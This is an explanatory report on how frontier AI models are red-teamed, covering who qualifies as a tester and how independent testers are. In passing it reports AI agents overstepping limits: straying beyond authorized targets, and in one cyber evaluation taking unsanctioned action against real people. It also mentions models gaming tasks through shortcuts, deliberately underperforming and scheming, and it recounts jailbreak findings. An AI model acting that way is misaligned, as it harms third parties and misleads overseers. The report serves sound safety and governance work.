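# Independent Adversarial Testing of Frontier AI: Who Is Qualified to Test and What Is Done with the Findings

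## What adversarial testing is and who takes part in it

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and testers mostly check whether it will give harmful help, such as usable advice on making a weapon or breaking into a network. Testing is independent when the testers are from outside the company that built the model and control their own methods and conclusions. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at one year behind the state of the art.

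The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes adversarial testing as "structured attempts to circumvent model safeguards and elicit harmful behaviors". A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add protections around it such as filters and account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak is a single attack pattern that works on many different requests, which makes it much more serious.

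### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

The word "testing" also covers several neighboring activities, and a good result in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A benchmark evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, does this when it estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Models in a batch get the same tasks and scoring, so their results are comparable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon was first estimated at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 after human reviewers disallowed the successes that the model had reached through shortcuts. Nobody attacks the model's safeguards in these evaluations, so the score measures the model's capability but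 not how easily a criminal could get access to it.

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. A 2021 New York City law, for example, requires audits of AI hiring tools, though the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. An audit may include adversarial tests, but it may also consist largely of reading records and interviewing staff. An auditor who does that well can still miss a jailbreak that a skilled attacker would find quickly.

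In a bug bounty, a company offers money to whoever reports a flaw. Suppose a developer promises a fixed sum to the first outsider who gets a chatbot past its filter on dangerous biology. Anyone who meets the entry conditions may try, but only the first to succeed earns anything, whereas a contracted tester earns a fee whatever the testing finds. If nobody claims the bounty, the result is hard to interpret, because the company may not know how many capable people tried or for how long.

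Expert probing is closer to red teaming and easily confused with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice. They used a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to answer any request, however harmful. Because the model did not refuse requests, the exercise measured what information it could provide and explain. Red teaming, in OpenAI's usage, instead stress-tests particular safeguards. Terminology varies, however. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to any measurement of a model or of the organization that runs it, whereas OpenAI reserves the word for a single test within a broader "assessment".

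### The parties

The developer owns the model, decides who may test it before release, and makes any repairs. Its in-house red team knows the system best and can work on it throughout development, but the team's employer has an interest in launching. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, with safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

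Contracted outside testers are mostly small specialist organizations. METR concentrates on long autonomous tasks, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo Research on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models as compensation, but some decline on principle. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

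Two government institutes also test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute has done so since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and employs specialists in attacking machine-learning systems. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit, published under its new name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also provides for voluntary agreements and emphasizes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, added Google DeepMind,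 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists draft guidance from the center that is open for comment until February 2027.

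Unpaid researchers are a looser group of academics, hobbyists and security enthusiasts. Most of them probe released products with the access of an ordinary customer. Occasionally a developer gives them earlier access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, for example, invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before launch. Outsiders without privileged access can find real faults, but Brundage and colleagues warn that major risks may not be visible to them. They also want legal "safe harbors" for good-faith research that follows established best practice.

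Regulators seldom attack models themselves. They set duties, receive reports and can ask whether a developer kept its commitments. California is now implementing its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. The European Commission's AI Office has a comparable role, with a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models.

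### One test from start to finish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with private testers, and the UK institute's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 is on record. These sources and a few details from other releases show fairly concretely how a test runs.

Adversarial testing begins with the choice of a tester, which the developer normally makes separately for each risk. OpenAI arranged outside testing of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking.

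Private testers next sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a pre-release snapshot, a version of the model that may differ from the one the public later gets. Before the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers worked for several months on a series of snapshots, which OpenAI describes as being at different stages of training and safety work. A weakness in an early snapshot may be gone by release, and a later change may introduce a new one. The parties also have to agree whether to leave the safeguards on, to test whether they hold, or turn them off, to test what the model could do without them. Some testers also see the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. In August 2026, after incidents during outside cyber tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards and the isolation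 of the test environment.

The testers then try to get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK institute a set of malicious requests about hacking, and the institute's experts looked for a way to make GPT-5.5 comply. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak that worked on every request, including in long sessions where the model used tools and acted over many steps. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one would have proved much less. The Frontier Model Forum says that outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new methods.

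Testers report what they found to the developer. Strictly speaking, a finding is a weakness that a tester has demonstrated and reported with enough evidence for the developer's engineers to reproduce it. The engineers then change the training, filters or monitoring, and someone retests the model to see whether the weakness is gone. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI itself retried the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds of automated attacks with in-house tools. Repeating an old attack can show that it no longer works, but not whether a variation on it would succeed.

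The developer decides whether to release a model, delay it, or restrict who may use it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Outside test results can also support a decision to release. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and cited METR's testing as consistent with that view.

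Publication is the last step. The developer issues a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards, often with a summary of the outside work. Testers may also publish a fuller account. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all done so after testing OpenAI's models, though they needed permission. The contract excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish require written approval before any publication, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Brundage and colleagues observe that the terms of such contracts are rarely visible to the public.

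### What testers can test

Dangerous knowledge is the most familiar target. Testers check whether a model could significantly help a motivated beginner develop, for instance, a biological weapon. They usually want the safeguards turned off for this test so they can measure how much harm would become possible if the safeguards failed.

Tests of the safeguards measure how likely that failure is. OpenAI reports that, on a set of jailbreak attempts it assembled for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, roughly one attempt in twelve still got through, and an attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about finding one that works than about the average.

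A newer target of testing is the conduct of agents, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks, can act on the outside world, and may do harm that no user asked for. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a very hard or impossible task and records whether it strays beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the commercial product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI produced these figures on its own test, so outsiders have good reason to repeat it. Such tests are themselves risky. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

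Testing a model does not test the security of the company that developed it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues therefore include the theft of models and user data among the four kinds of risk that an audit should cover, and they want auditors to examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally. The outside work that OpenAI lists for GPT-5 covered only the model.

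### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no common rule on who may be an auditor. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit, and the Frontier Model Forum describes accreditation as being at an early stage. Some of the loudest complaints come from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and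 Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both writers sell audits and would gain from rules that favor established firms, but the developers' own forum agrees with them that the gap exists. As far as the published wording goes, a company can keep this part of its promise by signing a contract with any outside firm by the end of December.

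## Deciding whether a tester is competent

Hiring an outside firm does little good if the firm cannot find the weaknesses that a real attacker would find. Developers and regulators usually judge this in advance from indirect signs: the tester's subject knowledge, skill in evaluating models, information security, track record and any accreditation. Red teaming has no standard definition of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, so nobody can yet compare rival testers on a common scale.

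### What each criterion can show

Subject expertise lets a tester judge how dangerous an answer is. A virologist who reads a model's advice on growing a pathogen can tell whether a novice could follow it and where the novice would go wrong. But the virologist may give up at the model's first refusal, when a practiced attacker would have had an answer within the hour. Expertise also affects which problems a tester looks for. Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming AI* gives the example of a healthcare chatbot, where a competitor's engineers may spot different faults than an academic laboratory would, and advocates for poorly served patients would explore other concerns.

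Evaluating models is a separate skill, and much of it is "elicitation", or getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives an agent the wrong tools, or stops it too early, will report that it cannot do something it can. Such mistakes nearly always make a model look safer than it is. Few people seem to have both skills. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists twelve earlier exercises that used expert red-teamers or domain experts, and only one, by Gehrmann and colleagues, is listed under both.

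A tester's information security limits what a developer can reasonably hand over, even though it does not help the tester find anything. Criminals would want a helpful-only model or a list of working jailbreaks.

A track record is the best available evidence of attacking skill, because the developer's engineers can confirm a finding by reproducing it. Clean results are much weaker evidence, because a tester who has found nothing in five models may be bad at the job. However, confidentiality clauses hide many findings from the next client. A developer could measure skill directly by giving each candidate an older model with known weaknesses and counting how many the candidate finds in a week, although this would favor testers who know the old attacks.

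Accreditation means that a third party checked a tester against a standard on a certain date. Its value depends on what the standard covers, and few standards so far cover attacks on AI models.

### The EU definition and its exemption

The European Union has put some of these criteria into writing. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, though it states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that sign it agree to have outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for "systemic risks", which include help with biological and other weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

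These outsiders must be "adequately qualified", which Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines by three conditions. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They need appropriate internal and external information security. They must also have agreed to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. The definition does not mention accreditation or a minimum number of past tests.

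Appendix 3.4 gives some idea of how much expertise is enough. It lists indicative qualifications for the members of an evaluation team:

- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

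A tester needs to meet only one of these criteria, and can meet the first or third without ever having bypassed a model's safeguards. The team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the subject, so a panel of only biologists would not qualify. But the developer may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that serves as a safe reference. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on suitable benchmarks, and there must be no known change in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The requirement about known changes does not cover weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

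The other case is when a developer searches for evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The shortage of qualified testers is a good reason for this exemption. In 2024, *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), said that robust evaluation depends on a supply of qualified auditors and red-teamers, and quoted a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the people ready to do the work. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter describe the market for top technical talent willing to work in government as extremely tight. Without an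 exemption, a developer facing a new kind of risk could break its commitment simply because no specialist in that risk was available.

Still, the wording gives developers a lot of discretion. The developer initially decides who is adequately qualified, and the appendix neither sets a minimum fee nor rules out contract terms that good testers tend to refuse. Suppose a developer advertises for an evaluator of loss-of-control risks, offers a low fee, and forbids any publication. After four weeks it has three weak applications and rejects them all. It has held a public call of the suggested length and failed to appoint anyone, but the Code does not specify whether an offer that no serious tester would accept counts as a search.

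The main protection is that the developer has to justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these rules, so the Office could ask each one that uses the exemption who applied, what the terms were and why it turned the applicants down. If the Office does not ask, a developer in a hurry can easily use the exemption to avoid outside evaluation. The requirement to weigh the added uncertainty would hardly stop it, because the developer judges that uncertainty itself and the Code gives no number for it.

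### What banks must ask of their testers

European banks work under much stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial companies to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least once every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against the company's live systems, without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Article 27 of DORA sets out who may do this work, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds numerical requirements.

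| | Outside testers of banks | Outside evaluators under the AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | A manager with at least 5 years in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with 2 years each | Significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models |
| Track record | At least five references; the team must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them | No set number |
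| Certification | Certification by an accreditation body in a member state, or adherence to a formal code of conduct or ethical framework | None |
| Insurance | Full professional indemnity cover, including for misconduct and negligence | None |
| Security | An independent assurance or audit report on how the tester manages the risks of the test | Appropriate security protocols |
| Who checks | A public authority, before the bank signs the contract | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
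| If nobody qualifies | The bank may hire a less qualified tester, and must reduce and record the added risk | The developer may go without, and must weigh the added uncertainty |

The last two rows matter most. A bank must show the authority its evidence about the tester before signing anything, and it may not go ahead if the authority considers the tester unqualified. The authority assigns at least two managers to each test, who should be skilled enough to challenge the testers' proposals. When qualified testers are unavailable, the rules relax the required credentials, but the test still takes place. The AI Code could adopt that arrangement without copying any of the numbers. A developer that could not find an ideal evaluator would then have to hire the best one available and explain how that evaluator fell short.

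The numbers themselves would transfer badly to AI testing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a rule that required five years of experience attacking chatbots would exclude almost everyone in 2026. Some of the best testers are university groups and small nonprofits, which could find insurance hard to afford. A tester can also satisfy the certification rule by adhering to a code of conduct, which is better evidence of professional behavior than of skill.

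The bank rules' distinction between penetration tests and red-team tests does carry over to AI. According to the regulation, a conventional penetration test examines technical flaws, often in a single system, whereas a red-team test follows an attack through an entire organization, including its people. Banks must therefore make sure that a firm can run the harder red-team test, even if it has run many penetration tests. An AI developer should be similarly careful with a firm that has only run benchmarks.

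### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Credentials would matter less if any large enough group, or a good enough program, found the same weaknesses as a few experts. The published experiments are only partly comparable, but they show that the choice of attacker can reverse a result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. The designers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tuned to each defense beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

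Crowds produce many attacks, though a few members produce most of them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models by 324 paid crowdworkers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Counting a crowd's members therefore overstates the effort behind its results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger public contest, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their instructions. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in thirty. At that rate, a small team that made only a few dozen attempts per agent could have missed many weaknesses.

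Anthropic has tested versions of the same defense first with invited testers and then with the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by new filters. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put an updated version online for about a week, and four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public testers were not necessarily more skilled, because Anthropic had changed the filters between the tests to block fewer harmless requests. But the invited testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak was a poor guide to how the updated version would hold up.

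Some comparisons favor human testers and others favor automated programs. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a site where people practice attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, but only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and those users may have been more skilled. The challenges also had definite solutions that a program could recognize, which is rarely true of questions such as whether an answer would help a terrorist.

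*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) had found people well ahead of automated attacks. Human testers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, against defenses that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. But the human testers could exchange many messages with the model, while each automated attack had only one, which may explain much of the gap. Both studies also used models that are now old, and automated attackers, which often run on language models themselves, have since become more capable.

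These experiments do not support a general ranking of experts, crowds and automated attackers, because none of them gave all three the same system and the same number of hours. They do suggest a division of labor in which programs try a known kind of attack thousands of times, while people decide what counts as harm in a new field and supply the first examples. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that this "cold-start" needs human experts from that field. A developer that hires an automated testing service should therefore ask who wrote the attack goals and who grades the answers.

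### Who should vouch for testers

Each developer currently has to judge testers for itself. An accreditation scheme would let developers rely on someone else's check, and Singapore now has such a scheme. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the scheme would be the first in Asia and would help companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their products before launch. The nonprofit behind it has since accredited a first group of firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

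The scheme checks the specific testing services that a firm offers against published guidelines, such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also considers the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and requires a commitment to do business in Singapore, which is unrelated to competence. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, a sensible period in a field that changes this fast. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time, and leaves out emergent risks and later changes to the system. Because the scheme is for firms that test applications of generative AI, such as a hospital's chatbot, a firm could earn accreditation without being able to tell whether a frontier model would help someone make a weapon.

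ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Those bodies check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, which they can do competently without knowing how to attack a model.

In the United States, accrediting auditors is still only a proposal. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to jobs, partly to keep developers from choosing their own examiners. In 2024, NTIA wrote that the need for expertise, independence and secrecy might favor certifying auditors. It also wrote that evaluators who lack agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate them too. Asking evaluators to show their work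 seems right for now, because an accreditor needs a settled test of competence and nobody has one for adversarial testing. A scheme that started too early could reward paperwork rather than skill. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm.

Certifying individuals would address a weakness in accrediting firms. A small company may owe its reputation to two excellent attackers and still hold its certificate after they move to a competitor. The bank rules guard against this by setting minimum experience for the people assigned to the test. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, began certifying individuals in AI auditing in 2025. An examination can confirm that someone knows established methods, but it is much less likely to identify who will invent new ones. No individual certificate could cover both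 virology and network intrusion.

Mingyan Liu would rely on institutions that the government already trusts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes that federally funded research centers assess frontier models' hacking abilities against the classified benchmarks planned under Executive Order 14409. The candidates, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, have secure facilities and receive no funding from developers. For each benchmark, they would report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision. The version of the proposal in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) estimates that the program would begin with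 15 to 30 evaluations a year, need 38 to 58 staff-years, and cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year.

Liu acknowledges that government auditors have criticized such centers for weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and mission creep, but replies that these are problems of management and cost and do not much reduce technical ability. This answer is fair but incomplete. Classified work on cybersecurity and machine learning is good evidence that a center has subject expertise and discretion, but weaker evidence that it can jailbreak a frontier model. A program limited to hacking would also leave biological and other risks for others to test.

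The most demanding standard comes from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because auditors cannot examine a role that none of them understands. This is persuasive for an audit of a whole company, since someone who has never prepared training data will struggle to notice that a data team has cut corners. Requiring it for every test would be excessive, because a person can find a jailbreak without knowing how the developer trained the model. It would also worsen the shortage of testers, because developers want to hire the people who could fill those roles.

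The opposing argument is that entry should stay open, because outsiders have found weaknesses that invited testers did not, as in Anthropic's public contest, and any list of credentials will exclude some talented amateurs. But with open entry, someone has to sort real findings from many weak ones, and no developer should give dangerous material to people it cannot identify. Much of the disagreement eases if the credentials required depend on the access requested. A tester who wants access to a helpful-only model or unreleased systems should have to prove expertise and security. Someone who attacks a public product with an ordinary account should only have to supply a finding that the developer can reproduce.

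### Three candidates for one model

Suppose that, before releasing a model, a developer wants outsiders to test its biological knowledge, its safeguards, its behavior as an agent and the security of its weights. A biosecurity laboratory, a penetration-testing firm and the organizer of a public contest offer their services.

The laboratory employs a dozen virologists and has never evaluated a language model. It meets only the first half of the EU Code's expertise condition, so it would not qualify alone. Its biosafety certificates concern pathogens and are no evidence that it can protect files. It could still do valuable work with an experienced evaluation group. The virologists could write realistic scenarios and grade a helpful-only model's answers, as OpenAI's panel of specialists did for ChatGPT Agent, while the evaluators ran the model on secure computers. The laboratory could not credibly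 report that the safeguards work, because its staff have no practice in bypassing them.

The penetration-testing firm has spent eight years attacking banks and has the references and insurance that DORA requires. It is a strong candidate for testing whether a thief could reach the model's weights or whether an agent could break out of its test environment. It could also judge whether the model's hacking advice would work in practice. Its bank references are little evidence that it can find jailbreaks, so before hiring it to test the safeguards, the developer should ask for AI-model findings that other engineers have reproduced. The firm can't help with tests involving biology.

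The contest has no fixed team, so the Code's conditions could only apply to its organizer. The developer cannot give participants a helpful-only model and would not want thousands of strangers trying to extract real instructions for a weapon. Participants could attack the safeguards of a nearly finished product with harmless stand-in requests that the developer has set the same filters to block. A successful attack would be a valid finding whatever the winner's qualifications. If nobody succeeds, the result is as hard to interpret as an unclaimed bug bounty, unless the organizer has recorded how much effort participants made. The results also may not hold for real weapon requests, because a filter may treat those differently from the stand-ins.

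The developer could reasonably hire all three and still have a gap, because none of them has shown that it can judge how an agent behaves over a long task, including whether the agent hides what it is doing. For that, the developer would need a specialist group such as METR or Apollo Research, and there are few of those.

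## Deciding whether a tester is independent

The few groups that can judge how an agent behaves over a long task tend to know the developers well. They rely on developers for access, and staff move between the two. These ties matter little for a jailbreak that engineers can reproduce, which is valid whoever paid for the work. But nobody can reproduce a judgment that a risk is low, so readers have to trust that the tester looked hard and reported everything important.

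A tester with some ties to the developer may still be better than the developer testing its own models. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organization Humane Intelligence, criticized the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### Seven questions about a tester

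A tester can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

- Does the developer or one of its rivals own part of the tester, or do the tester's staff own shares in either?
- Who pays for the test, and does the payment depend on the result?
- Does the tester do other business with the developer, such as consulting?
- Who chooses the methods?
- Who has the final say over the published text?
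- What could the developer do to a tester that reports something embarrassing?
- Does the tester need the developer to invite it back?

Public records can often show who owns a tester. Control over the tester's methods and the text of its report is set out in confidential contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore had to rely on observable signs of independence when it assessed twelve evaluation projects against AEF-1, a standard for independent testing. It is even harder to check whether a tester's need to be invited back affects its report, because a tester that softens a sentence to keep a client happy leaves no record of it.

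### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, published the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules by which others judge them. Many professions do the same, but it gives outsiders a reason to look for what the rules leave out.

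AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom of analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. It comes with a checklist for each evaluation.

Section 2.2 requires that "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer of the system under test, so a subsidiary of the developer would plainly fail. An ordinary fee does not seem to count as control, because SecureBio, which helped write the standard, accepts fees.

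Under Section 2.4, the evaluator only has to disclose conflicts of interest. The general condition is that "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." More specifically, Section 2.4(3) covers ownership stakes, including those that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and Section 2.4(5) covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

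*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in these clauses. The employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals' rules cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered no to the employment question for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Someone who had recently left OpenAI also worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

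The control clause also has a gap. It applies only to the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching it. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

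Bak-Coleman's examples do not show that METR hid anything. He links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks, and the general condition in section 2.4 would cover those talks anyway. But evaluators decide for themselves which conflicts are relevant unless they are asked about specific ones. Two more questions, about jobs in the past four years and about current offers, would largely fix this. Even then, disclosing a conflict gives readers a reason for suspicion but no way to tell how much it affected the result. The heart specialists' rule avoids this problem by removing the conflicted person from the decision.

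### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio, the biology specialist, has published principles that build on AEF-1. It asks companies to cover its costs for some work and accepts no money for other work. In both cases, it discloses the arrangement in its public reports. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports. It asks for versions of the model without safety training or filters, and states in the report if it considers its access inadequate. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove results to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

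Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond the standard. It keeps one set of test tasks to itself and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the others. It withholds the solutions to its other private tasks and reports only overall statistics, so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions. These precautions matter for independence because a developer that knows the test questions can influence the result without pressuring the tester. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where it considers disclosure appropriate, which makes it harder for the developer to quote the findings selectively.

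All of these are promises by the tester, and a contract with the developer could conflict with them. SecureBio did publish a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the approval clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts, if it applied, did not prevent publication. The clause would matter much more if the findings were bad. A prospective client or a regulator should therefore ask to see the publication clause as well as the principles. A tester that charges only for its costs is also still under some pressure to keep its clients, because those costs presumably include salaries, and a small organization that loses a client may have to lay people off.

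### METR's pilot with four developers

The most candid public account of a tester under this kind of pressure comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

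The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so the pilot was a clear improvement.

Any company could withdraw from the round for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could apparently read METR's private assessment, dislike it, and drop out without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started and withdrew. In its next round, METR could announce the participants on the first day, so that any withdrawal would be public.

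The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgment subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note.

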